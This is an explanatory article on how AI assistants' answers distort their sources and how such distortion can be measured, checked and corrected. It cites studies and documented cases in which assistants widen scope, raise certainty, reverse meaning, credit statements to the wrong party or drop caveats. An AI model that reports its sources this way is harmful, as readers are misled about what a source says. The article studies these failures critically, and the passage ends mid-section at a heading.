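# When an AI Answer Distorts Its Source: Qualifying, Measuring, Revising, Narrowing or Declining

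## What it means for an answer to distort its source

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot often answer a question by reporting on another text. A user might paste in a medical abstract and ask for the gist, or ask about the news and get a paragraph drawn from a few web pages. The large language model behind the assistant (a program that learns from a vast body of text how to produce more of it) writes the answer in new words, which can change the meaning. An answer distorts its source when it attributes to the source something that is not there, presents what is there more strongly, more broadly or more weakly than the source does, or leaves something out in a way that misleads.

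Human writers also distort their sources. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) paired 800 findings from scientific papers with reports of them in news stories or tweets, and had people with degrees in the field label both. The report made a different causal claim in 54% of the pairs and a more general claim in 49%. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared experts' summaries of medical articles with summaries of the same articles by language models from early 2025 or earlier. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

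### Source, claim, supported

The source is the text an answer reports on, such as an article, a study, a patient's record or a retrieved web page. A claim is a statement in the answer that a reader can check separately against the source. One sentence may contain several claims.

A claim counts as supported when the source states or implies it, at the strength and scope the answer gives it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021), offers a test for whether a source states or implies a claim. The claim passes if an ordinary listener would agree with it when it is prefaced by "according to the source". In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says that his album *Wonderwall Music* was released in November 1968. The passage doesn't state that he was 25 when the album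 came out, but the claim passes because it follows from the dates by simple arithmetic. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested on its own until someone specifies who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to.

Papers disagree somewhat about how much inference to allow. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its automatic evaluator to accept only what the source supports directly or what follows trivially. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate class for sentences that the document logically implies without stating, and reserves the label "fabricated" for sentences that neither the document nor outside knowledge can support. Some sentences fit neither class. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The document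 alone doesn't imply this, because the reader must already know that those three films are the trilogy, but the claim isn't fabricated either. It seems sensible to allow common knowledge of that sort, but not inferences that require a second document.

### Faithful is not the same as accurate

An answer is faithful if it is true to its source, even a mistaken one, and accurate if it is true of the world, regardless of what the source contains. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms interchangeable. The survey follows those who measure facts against the world.

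An answer can be faithful to its source or factually accurate without being both. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model summarizing a bogus recipe for an omelette made with cow eggs. A summary that conveys all the steps is perfectly faithful, even though cow eggs don't exist.

The opposite case comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a catalogue of failures that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union drew up after public broadcasters examined more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, Copilot cited "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, for the claim that climate change had made forest fires in the region much more likely. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. If Barnes is right, the answer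 is accurate about the climate but attributes the claim to the wrong source.

AI answers can even become more accurate while the pages they link to support them less. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on a test by the AI company Oumi of the AI Overviews in Google's search results. With the older Gemini 2 model, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers. With Gemini 3, which gave more correct answers, the share was 56%. An AI system did the checking, so these figures include its mistakes. Linking to a page that doesn't support a sentence is also a less direct distortion than stating that the page contains it.

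Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original paper and did not ask whether the paper's own conclusions were warranted. By that standard, a summary that tones down an overstated paper without saying so is unfaithful, even if it leaves the reader better informed.

### The kinds of distortion

Researchers classify distortions in several ways. Wührl and colleagues track causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) built a checking model that sorts errors into six types, including flipped negations and swapped names. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) look only at certainty, which they treat as separate from whether a claim is true. The six kinds of distortion described below matter most for choosing a remedy. The examples are documented cases, all from AI systems except the one about weight, which comes from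 a public report of a scientific paper.

| Kind | In the source | In the answer | Case from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope widened | Seven cases of bird flu in the UK | Seven cases in the UK and Europe | Yezza and colleagues |
| Certainty raised or lowered | Chronic lung disease is one possible explanation of a feature on a chest X-ray | Chronic lung disease is the explanation | Belem and colleagues |
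| Association turned into cause | Fathers' conversations about weight go together with dieting in adolescents | Parents who talk to kids about weight could cause eating disorders | Wührl and colleagues |
| Meaning reversed | Pope Francis has died and Leo XIV is pope | Pope Francis is the current pope | Yezza and colleagues |
| Statement credited to the wrong party | Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister, calls a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | Volodymyr Zelensky calls it that | Yezza and colleagues |
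| Caveat left out | Of 219 extreme weather events, only 29 had enough data; climate change intensified 25 of those | Of 219 events, climate change intensified 25 | Yezza and colleagues |

Every number in the weather answer is correct, but the answer misleads because it omits the caveat that only 29 of the 219 events could be assessed. Climate change intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. Without the caveat, the reader sees 25 out of 219, or 11%, and concludes that climate change plays a minor part.

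One sentence can distort its source in several ways at once. The report about weight turns a correlation into a cause and widens "fathers" to "parents". It also adds "could", a hedge (a word that lowers the certainty of a claim), although the paper stated its correlation firmly. In rewriting tasks set by Belem and colleagues, by contrast, most language models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it.

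Widened scope is often hard to spot because a change in grammar can cause it. Peters and Chin-Yee describe three such shifts. The first turns a result about a counted group into a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second puts a past-tense result about the people in one study into the present tense, so that it seems to hold for everyone now. The third turns a description into advice, as when the finding that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefited from a therapy becomes a recommendation that they get it.

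An answer can also misattribute a claim by leaving out who made it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three AI tools about a collection of documents on the legal fight over TikTok. One senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Twelve of the 40 answers contained unsupported material, most of it overinterpretation of this sort, with few invented names or numbers. The sample was small and a single author labelled it, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the rate.

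The most extreme distortion is invention, where an answer attributes a claim to a source that contains nothing like it. Published figures mix invention with subtler distortions in confusing ways. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) graded 761,495 citations by ten AI models with web search on a five-level scale: supported, amplified (a critical qualifier is missing), contradicted (a hedged claim becomes unconditional, or the meaning flips), misattributed and fabricated. It reports that 30.6% of citations distort their sources, but this figure counts only the two worst levels, misattributed and fabricated. It excludes citations that drop a critical qualifier or reverse the source's meaning.

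### Why a shorter answer need not be a distorted one

Any summary loses detail, and if every loss counted as a distortion, only a copy would be faithful. Rules for scoring faithfulness generally allow for this. *Averaging Bias* accepts changes of style as long as the factual content stays the same. *HumaniBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that handle both images and text, counts an omission against an answer only if the omission misrepresents the source or implies something false, and usually accepts the loss of minor details.

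An answer can compress its source fairly, but it distorts the source if someone who reads only the answer would reach a different conclusion than someone who reads the source with the same question in mind. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union used a similar standard when they counted an issue as significant only if it could materially mislead the user. They found such an issue in 45% of the answers they examined.

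The test depends on the question, which is a strength but also makes some cases hard. Asked about Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT said that Jordan Bardella, her possible replacement as a presidential candidate, lacked "experience". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that the source suggested he lacked "preparation", and called the nuance very relevant. Either word will do for a reader who only wants to know who might stand, but they point to different faults for someone judging whether he is ready for office.

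Peters and Chin-Yee are stricter. They hold that when a user asks only for a summary, any widening beyond the original is a fault, though they grant that general statements can make science easier to follow and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means now. Their method counts a shift from past to present tense as a broader conclusion whether or not it would mislead a reader, so some of what they count as overgeneralization would pass the reader test.

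### An invented example, and the remedies

Suppose a source reads as follows. It is invented, as is the supplement.

> In a 12-week trial of 212 adults with mild hypertension, the supplement was associated with a mean fall of 4 mmHg in systolic pressure. The effect may not hold in patients over 70.

(Hypertension is high blood pressure. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading, in millimetres of mercury.) A user asks whether the supplement works, and the assistant's answer makes four claims:

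- The supplement lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension.
- The trial had 212 adults.
- It lasted 12 weeks.
- The supplement works at any age.

The answer gives the trial's size and length correctly. However, "lowers" turns an association into a cause, and "people with hypertension" includes severe cases that the trial excluded. Some trials do establish causes, by randomly assigning people to a treatment or a comparison group, but this source mentions neither random assignment nor a comparison group, and it describes the result only as "associated with" the treatment.

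The claim about age is worse because it replaces a warning with its opposite. A 75-year-old reader would conclude that the supplement will help, even though the source gives a specific reason to doubt that at their age. But an answer claiming that the supplement fails after 70 would also be a distortion, because the source doesn't establish that.

Measuring distortion means comparing each claim with the source and recording how far and in which direction it differs, without changing the answer. The other four responses do change the answer, and the claim about age shows how they differ. Qualifying keeps the claim but marks its strength, scope or reliability: "The supplement works at any age, though the evidence for older patients is uncertain." Revising replaces the claim with what is in the source, at the same level of detail: "The effect may not hold in patients over 70." Narrowing means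 saying less, here by dropping the sentence about age or making it vaguer. This reduces coverage, the share of the source's important points that the answer still conveys. Declining, or abstaining, means making no claim on the matter and telling the user so: "I can't tell you whether it works at every age."

Narrowing and declining are easy to confuse because both remove a claim, but a user can see a refusal and can't see that a sentence was dropped. A disclaimer is a remark, separate from the report of the source, in which the AI gives its own view or doubt, such as "Twelve weeks is too short to show lasting benefit." The AI can add a disclaimer to a faithful report, but adding one doesn't correct a report that distorts its source.

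### Known and suspected distortion

A distortion is known when the AI system has the relevant passage and the passage settles the point. It is suspected when there is reason to doubt the claim but the system can't be sure what the source contains or means. Having the passage doesn't guarantee that the system will use it. ChatGPT, for example, failed to use the news that Pope Francis had died, even though it was in the source it cited.

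Often the source passage can't be retrieved. Seo and colleagues tried to fetch each of the 396,670 web addresses that their ten models had cited, and 41.7% of the attempts failed, mostly because pages blocked automated visitors, needed scripts to load or came in file formats the crawler couldn't handle. The models' own search tools may have reached some of those pages, but a system that checks an answer afterward using only the links would have about as much trouble as the researchers did.

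It can be unclear whether an answer distorts its source even when both texts are available. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) attributes failed checks to an evaluator that isn't sophisticated enough, or to a source or statement that is hard to understand. Certainty is especially hard to judge. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, and the participants' agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

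*Averaging Bias* tells its evaluator to count doubtful cases as failures. This is reasonable when the goal is to flag possible distortions, but it groups sentences that nobody could check with sentences that contradict the source.

How a system can repair the answer depends on how much of the source it has. With the full text of the supplement study, it can replace "works at any age" with the sentence about patients over 70. If it has only a search snippet that breaks off after "4 mmHg", nothing in the snippet supports the claim about age. The missing text might contradict the claim, support it or never mention age, and the system has no wording to put in its place.

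## Measuring how far an answer has moved from its source

A system that has the source text can compare the answer with it claim by claim and score the differences. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) surveyed more than 40 studies of how to do this for summaries and found that the scores often agree poorly with human judgement. The score is easy to calculate once each claim has been labelled correctly, but the labelling is hard.

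### From an answer to a set of labels

In the standard procedure, a program splits the answer into claims, finds the source passage relevant to each claim, labels the claim by how well that passage supports it, and combines the labels.

The simplest way to split an answer is to treat each sentence as one claim. A language model can split it more finely by rewriting it as a list of single facts, so that "the trial followed 212 adults for 12 weeks" becomes two claims. The finer split makes it easier to see what went wrong, but *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) cites earlier work in which it barely improved the labels. Checking a whole paragraph at once, however, does let errors through. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a checking program that their company sells. In one set of news summaries, most of them several sentences long, 57 contained something unsupported.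 The program caught 33 of these, partly by checking one sentence at a time, while a commercial model that checked each summary as a whole caught 21.

Some sentences don't belong in the count. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) had people trace the statements in 1,200 AI answers to their origins. Retrieved passages accounted for 87% of the statements. The rest repeated the user's question, followed from earlier statements in the answer, or drew on the model's general knowledge. A sentence such as "I cannot find an answer from your documents" doesn't report the source, so a program can leave it out. Sentences from general knowledge need more care, because a reader may think they come from the source.

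The relevant passage is easy to find in a source as short as the supplement abstract. With a long source, a program can compare the claim with each section and keep the highest score, since one supporting section is enough. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, using eight collections of long summaries that people had labelled. Keeping the highest score across sections and then averaging across the summary's sentences matched the human labels better than the other ways of combining scores. Giving GPT-4o the whole source at once worked slightly better, but its accuracy shifted by as much as 7.8 percentage points when the researchers reordered the same documents, so they recommend the section-by-section method.

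That method can fail when a claim combines facts from two distant parts of the source, because no single section supports the whole claim. Godbole and Jia ran one checker on long documents split into pieces of about 500 tokens (word fragments). When a claim's wording drew on more than one piece, the result changed to "unsupported" more than 10% of the time on most of their datasets.

Two sorts of program do the labelling. An entailment model is trained for one task, deciding whether one text follows from another. A judge model is a general language model that receives the passage, the claim and written instructions. The usual formula for an entailment label, as Xu and colleagues give it for citations, is:

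> label = NLI(cited passages joined together, claim), where the label is 1 if the claim follows and 0 if it doesn't

Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). A label of 0 or 1 doesn't distinguish an exaggeration from a flat contradiction. Many checkers therefore use three labels, which separate claims the source contradicts from claims it never addresses. Others use a graded scale. Xu and colleagues had people rate citations from 1 to 5, and their automatic ratings on that scale correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, compared with about 0.42 for the best of the older entailment scores. Part of that gap arises because the human raters also considered whether a cited page was credible or redundant, which an entailment model can't assess.

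### Support, coverage and severity

The most common score is the share of supported claims:

> support = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

Two of the four claims in the supplement answer, the number of adults and the length of the trial, are right, and the other two are distorted, so its support is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Under a stricter rule, which Godbole and Jia apply to whole responses, an answer passes only if every claim in it is supported, so the supplement answer fails.

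Support has an obvious loophole. An assistant that replied only "The trial had 212 adults" would score a perfect 1, although it hasn't told the user anything about whether the supplement works. Coverage closes the loophole by starting from the source:

> coverage = important points that the answer conveys ÷ important points in the source

To measure coverage, a person or a model must first list the important points. For the supplement abstract, a reasonable list has five: the length of the trial, the number of adults, their mild hypertension, the association with a fall of 4 mmHg, and the doubt about patients over 70. The four-claim answer conveys two of these correctly, so its coverage is 0.4. The reply about the 212 adults conveys one, so its coverage is 0.2. A different question would produce a different list, so a coverage figure means little without the question that prompted it.

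Judge models also seem to be worse at measuring coverage than support. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this problem in AI-written clinical notes, where judges confirm what a note contains more readily than they detect what is missing.

Neither score takes account of how badly a claim is distorted or how much it matters. A severity-weighted score does both:

> distortion = Σ(w × d) ÷ Σw

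Here *d* is how distorted a claim is, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), *w* is the claim's weight, and Σ means the sum over all claims. Suppose *d* is 0.5 for an overstated claim and 1 for a contradicted one, and the two medical claims weigh five times as much as the two about the trial's size and length.

| Claim | Degree (d) | Weight (w) | w × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplement lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
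| The trial had 212 adults | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It lasted 12 weeks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The supplement works at any age | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 12 | 7.5 |

The score is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375, without weights and 7.5 ÷ 12, or 0.625, with them. Weighting also limits how much harmless facts can lower a bad answer's score. If the assistant added six more correct details of weight 1, the unweighted score would fall to 0.15, which would make the answer look acceptable, while the weighted score would fall only to 0.42.

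The weights and the figure of 0.5 for an overstatement are judgements. Nothing in the source makes a medical claim five times as important as the length of the trial. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI models, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. With 24 in place of 5, the supplement answer would score 0.72. *First, do NOHARM* set its multipliers by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That's a sensible way to design a ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one.

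People and models applying the same rules also disagree about how important a fact is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two graders rated 613 clinical facts as critical, supporting or peripheral and disagreed on 93 (15.2%). The benchmark gives each disputed fact the lower grade and flags it, so readers can at least see which weights are uncertain.

A severity score is easier to interpret if zero stands for something familiar. *CRIMSON* (2026), a score for AI-written radiology reports, adds up correct findings and subtracts errors, both weighted by clinical significance. When the patient has abnormal findings, a report scores 0 if it is no more useful than a standard template saying everything is normal. A negative score suggests that correcting the report would take a radiologist more effort than filling in the template.

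### Changes in certainty

The degrees in the supplement table are rough guesses. For certainty, Belem and colleagues have tried to measure the change directly. They begin with a subtraction:

> certainty difference = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

Certainty runs from 0 to 1, and a positive difference means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. The main statistic, the rate of certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites whose certainty differs from the source's.

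Existing tools are poor at rating how certain a single text sounds. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver plays an important part in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" the idea. Belem and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts side by side. The prompt labels them Text A and Text B and doesn't reveal which is the original. The judge lists the signs of certainty in each, then chooses from a five-point scale that runs from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle.

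Judge models can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. When both verdicts favoured the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the weaker verdict. When the verdicts favoured different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. The result is a number from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

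They also compared the judge with their 129 human annotators on 240 pairs. The annotators agreed only weakly with one another. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' consensus, while the average annotator's had a correlation of 0.34 with the consensus of the others. The judge's verdicts are therefore closer to the group's opinion than a typical annotator's, which is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of sentences. A single verdict can still be odd. One X-ray report said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a plain-language version said it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The judge rated the second as clearly more certain, though it is hard to see why.

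Five models each did four tasks: paraphrasing 397 scientific findings, rewriting those findings as if for *The New York Times*, paraphrasing sentences from chest X-ray reports, and simplifying those sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
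| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

These figures count slight shifts along with clear ones, so they measure how often certainty changes rather than how far. They are still high, since the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of the news versions that human writers wrote from the same findings, though those writers had other aims and more context.

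The models generally tended to raise certainty, most strongly when the source was tentative. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of low-certainty scientific findings, while the models lowered the certainty of 20 to 50% of high-certainty findings. Llama 3.3 was an exception on X-ray sentences, lowering their certainty more often than it raised it. Another exception was GPT-5.4, a larger model that the researchers tested on fewer tasks. It changed the certainty of 46.1% of findings in news style but raised it in only 15.1%, so about two-thirds of its changes lowered certainty.

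Larger models weren't consistently better. In news style, the share of changed rewrites fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7, but the Claude models barely differed on X-ray paraphrases. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 69.5% of the news rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rates on both tasks, 39.5% for news and 11.1% for X-rays. An older classifier from outside the GPT family ranked the GPT models in the same order, which matters because GPT-5.4-mini was also the judge and may have favored its own rewrites.

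The researchers then had each model paraphrase its own output over five rounds. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised it in 20% of cases after one round and in 40% after five. This may be because X-ray reports contain about three times as many hedges and similar expressions per word as the scientific findings, leaving more for each round to remove, but Belem and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. An answer based on a summary of a summary could drift in the same way.

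Rates were lower when the models worked on whole documents. Across 500 academic abstracts, 15 to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Across 800 X-ray reports, the rate was 2 to 5%. The researchers haven't validated the document version of their judge against human judgments, and they call these results initial evidence.

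Adding instructions to the prompt reduced these errors but did not prevent most of them. Belem and colleagues tested three instructions on the scientific tasks: preserve the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and preserve the certainty of the original. With all three in place, the average error rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style. Only the third instruction removed most of the shift toward greater certainty, and even then about 40% of rewrites were more or less certain than the original. The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that fail.

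They also tried greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word instead of choosing with some randomness. This made certainty distortion 9 to 20% more common, depending on the model, although developers often expect greedy decoding to make outputs more reliable. Most of the additional distortions raised certainty.

The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and there seems to be no published measurement of certainty distortion in later models. Related evidence gives little reason to assume the problem has gone away. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize a text. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5 to 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

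### How often checkers miss or invent distortions

The broadest measure of how reliable checkers are is LLM-AggreFact, a public test of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Humans have labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. The test ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's program scored 79.5%, a statistical tie with the best system already on the leaderboard.

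That program accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones, so it wrongly flags nearly a fifth of supported claims and misses nearly a quarter of unsupported ones. Two of the commercial models it draws on, when used alone, accept more supported claims (about 89%) but catch fewer unsupported ones (about 66%).

How reliable a warning is also depends on how common distortions are. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are distorted. At these rates, the program would catch 77 of the 100 but also flag about 163 of the 900 sound claims, so only about one warning in three would be correct.

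Some distortions are much easier to catch than others. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) took claims about decisions of New York's highest court and had a language model distort them in seven ways. They then had seven judge models check the claims against the full decisions.

| How the claim was altered | Average share labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| A condition removed or changed | 97% |
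| The outcome reversed | 96% |
| One name swapped for another in the decision | 91% |
| The majority's view credited to the dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| A plausible detail added | 81% |
| A comment added on an argument nobody raised | 80% |
| An earlier case added that the decision never cites | 72% |

The judges accepted as supported only 4.3% of claims with one of the first four alterations, which contradict the decision, but 15.4% of claims with one of the last three, which add something the decision doesn't say. Similarly, a judge checking the supplement answer should easily catch "works at any age", which conflicts with a sentence in the source. It would be more likely to accept "the supplement had no serious side effects", because the source never mentions side effects and the claim sounds like something a trial would report.

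The results vary widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash was right about 97% of all the claims, while Llama 3.3 accepted nearly half of the claims that had no basis in the decision. Gemini 3 Flash had extracted the real legal claims that the test was modelled on, which may have helped it. The high score for changed conditions comes from blunt edits, such as turning "admissible if" into "admissible regardless of", so the test doesn't show that models would notice when a past-tense result about one group of patients becomes a present-tense statement about everyone.

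Automated judges made some mistakes by relying on background knowledge. One court decision mentioned a violation of New York's traffic law and identified the section only by number. The claim described the case as leaving the scene of an accident with injuries, and most of the judges accepted it. The section does cover that offense, but Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the description appears nowhere in the decision, so a reader would need the statute to confirm it.

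Checkers are also weak at detecting small changes to copied text, which matters because many distortions consist of a single missing "may". Godbole and Jia tested five checkers that were among the best in early 2025. When an unsupported claim in a summary or a long answer shared most of its wording with the source, the checkers caught it only about half the time. They also rejected too many accurate claims that used very different wording. Newer checkers are more accurate overall, but the problem remains. In the news summaries where Hobbs and Hinson caught 33 of 57 errors, the typical error was one wrong detail in an otherwise correct text, and the six strongest systems on the leaderboard had a balanced accuracy of only 64 to 68%.

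Checkers with similar overall scores can also flag different claims as wrong. The two best in the study by Godbole and Jia scored 76.2% and 77.4%, but on 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged were flagged by both. A developer who looked only at the errors one checker found would get a partial view of what was going wrong.

Much of this evidence concerns English. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) found that a small open model judged faithfulness with about 70% balanced accuracy in English and 58% in German and Hindi. After training on accurate and deliberately corrupted summaries, all in English, it reached 78% in English, 70% in German and 81% in Hindi. The questions differed between languages, so the figures don't isolate the effect of language, but they suggest that a checker's English score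 is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages.

Medical evaluations can miss errors when they don't check individual claims. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors, such as a wrong dose, in AI answers to health questions. They scored the answers with rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should do, and the most common result was an unchanged score. They then checked the claims in 380 pairs of original and altered answers with equal rubric scores against search results. This method picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and marked it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims independently, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors. The test also measures accuracy more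 than faithfulness, because it compared the answers with search results instead of a fixed source.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *Averaging Bias* examined summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five judge models all flagged the same sentence. An annotator reread 78 such sentences and agreed with the judges on 61. People who rate a whole summary apparently overlook a bad sentence among good ones. Some of the flags that benchmarks count as false alarms must therefore be correct, so the best checkers are probably a little better than their scores suggest.

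### What a score is good for

The most promising use of these checks is to trigger a remedy. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge model scores the draft, and if the score falls below a threshold, the system searches for sources again or refuses to answer. But a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which sentences to fix. Given only the supplement answer's score of 0.375, the system might throw away the two correct claims along with the others. The labels on individual claims are more useful here than the total, and the weights can help the system decide which flagged claim to deal with first.

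Because many warnings are false, the system's response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Rereading the passage when a claim is flagged takes little effort, but automatically deleting the claim would remove a lot of sound material. Godbole and Jia advise developers to test a checker on human-labelled examples from their own field before relying on it. They found that adjusting the checker's threshold on such examples made its estimates of error rates more accurate.

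*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* points out that even a judge that caught 95% of unsupported answers would miss one in twenty. A language model that judges another may also share its blind spots. Using models from different companies can help. When both commercial models in Hobbs and Hinson's study accepted a claim with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. But this settled only a fifth of the claims, so a third, more expensive model was needed to check the rest.

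A score can also help to choose between two drafts if the same checker scores both against the same source. Godbole and Jia tested a similar use, comparing pairs of whole AI systems. Two leading checkers misjudged 20% and 26% of the pairs, either reporting a difference where human labels showed none or missing a real one. Neither checker reversed a real difference. But each system in that study had produced many outputs, whereas a draft with four claims has too few for errors to average out. If a checker wrongly accepted "works at any age", the weighted score of the supplement answer would drop from 0.625 to 0.21.

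For that reason, having a judge compare the two drafts directly, in both orders, is probably better, as Belem and colleagues do for certainty. The checker's bias toward copied wording can also skew the comparison if one draft quotes the source and the other paraphrases it. The comparison also has to include coverage, or the shorter draft will tend to win because it contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

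Showing the score to the reader is the least useful option. A distortion of 0.625 has no unit, depends on weights the reader didn't choose, and implies more accuracy than any current checker has. A 75-year-old also can't tell from it which sentence to distrust. OpenAI's default for its models is to avoid expressing confidence as a number. Showing the flagged claim beside the source passage is more useful, because the reader can compare two sentences about age in a few seconds without having to trust the checker.

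## Qualifying a claim without distorting it again

Qualifying a claim is the smallest change an assistant can make to an answer, since it can take only one word, but it is easy to get wrong. "May" can mean that the source is uncertain, that the AI isn't sure what the source means, or that the AI doubts the source is right. A reader who can't tell which is meant may attribute the AI's doubts to the source, or dismiss the source's own warning as AI caution.

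### Whose doubt is it?

Restoring the abstract's qualifiers changes the supplement answer from "The supplement lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension" to "The supplement was associated with lower blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension." These qualifiers are part of the finding, not caution added by the AI, so an answer that omits them reports a different finding.

The AI may also doubt its own reading of an ambiguous source. An assistant that has only the abstract of a trial could write: "According to the abstract, the effect may not hold in patients over 70, but I can't tell whether older patients responded less or were too few to judge." The words "I can't tell" show that this doubt is the AI's, and the user can see from the two readings what to look for in the full paper.

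Disagreement with the source belongs in a disclaimer after the report of what the source says. For example, the lack of a comparison group is a fair criticism of the abstract, but the abstract doesn't include it. An answer could say, "The trial found a mean fall of 4 mmHg. The abstract mentions no comparison group, so I would caution that the fall may have had another cause."

All three can end up as the same vague sentence, such as "The supplement may be associated with a small fall in blood pressure." That sentence distorts the abstract, which reports the association in the trial without hedging and uses "may" only about patients over 70. When an assistant restores a qualifier, it should be able to cite the words in the source that justify it. If the doubt is the assistant's own, the assistant should say so.

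### Why a hedge doesn't fix a known distortion

The claim about age could be hedged as "The supplement works at any age, though the evidence for older patients is uncertain." One objection is that a system with the whole abstract could instead report what the abstract says about older patients.

This objection seems decisive when the distortion is known. The hedged version still credits the abstract with a claim about all ages that isn't in it. Its second half leaves out the specific age given in the source, so a 75-year-old has to guess how much of the first half still applies. The hedged sentence is also longer, at 14 words, than "The effect may not hold in patients over 70," which has nine.

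The objection is weaker when a claim's only error is a missing qualifier. If an answer states that the effect "does not hold" in patients over 70, but the wording in the abstract is "may not hold," changing "does" to "may" both qualifies the claim and revises it to match the source.

The objection also depends on the claim being clearly distorted, and often the assistant has only some evidence that it is. Even then, "may" isn't necessarily the right response. Rereading the passage may settle the question. If the passage is ambiguous or incomplete, the assistant can describe that problem: "The search result breaks off before any mention of age." This tells the user much more than "may" does, without suggesting that the researchers were unsure.

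### When a source conflicts with what the model has learned

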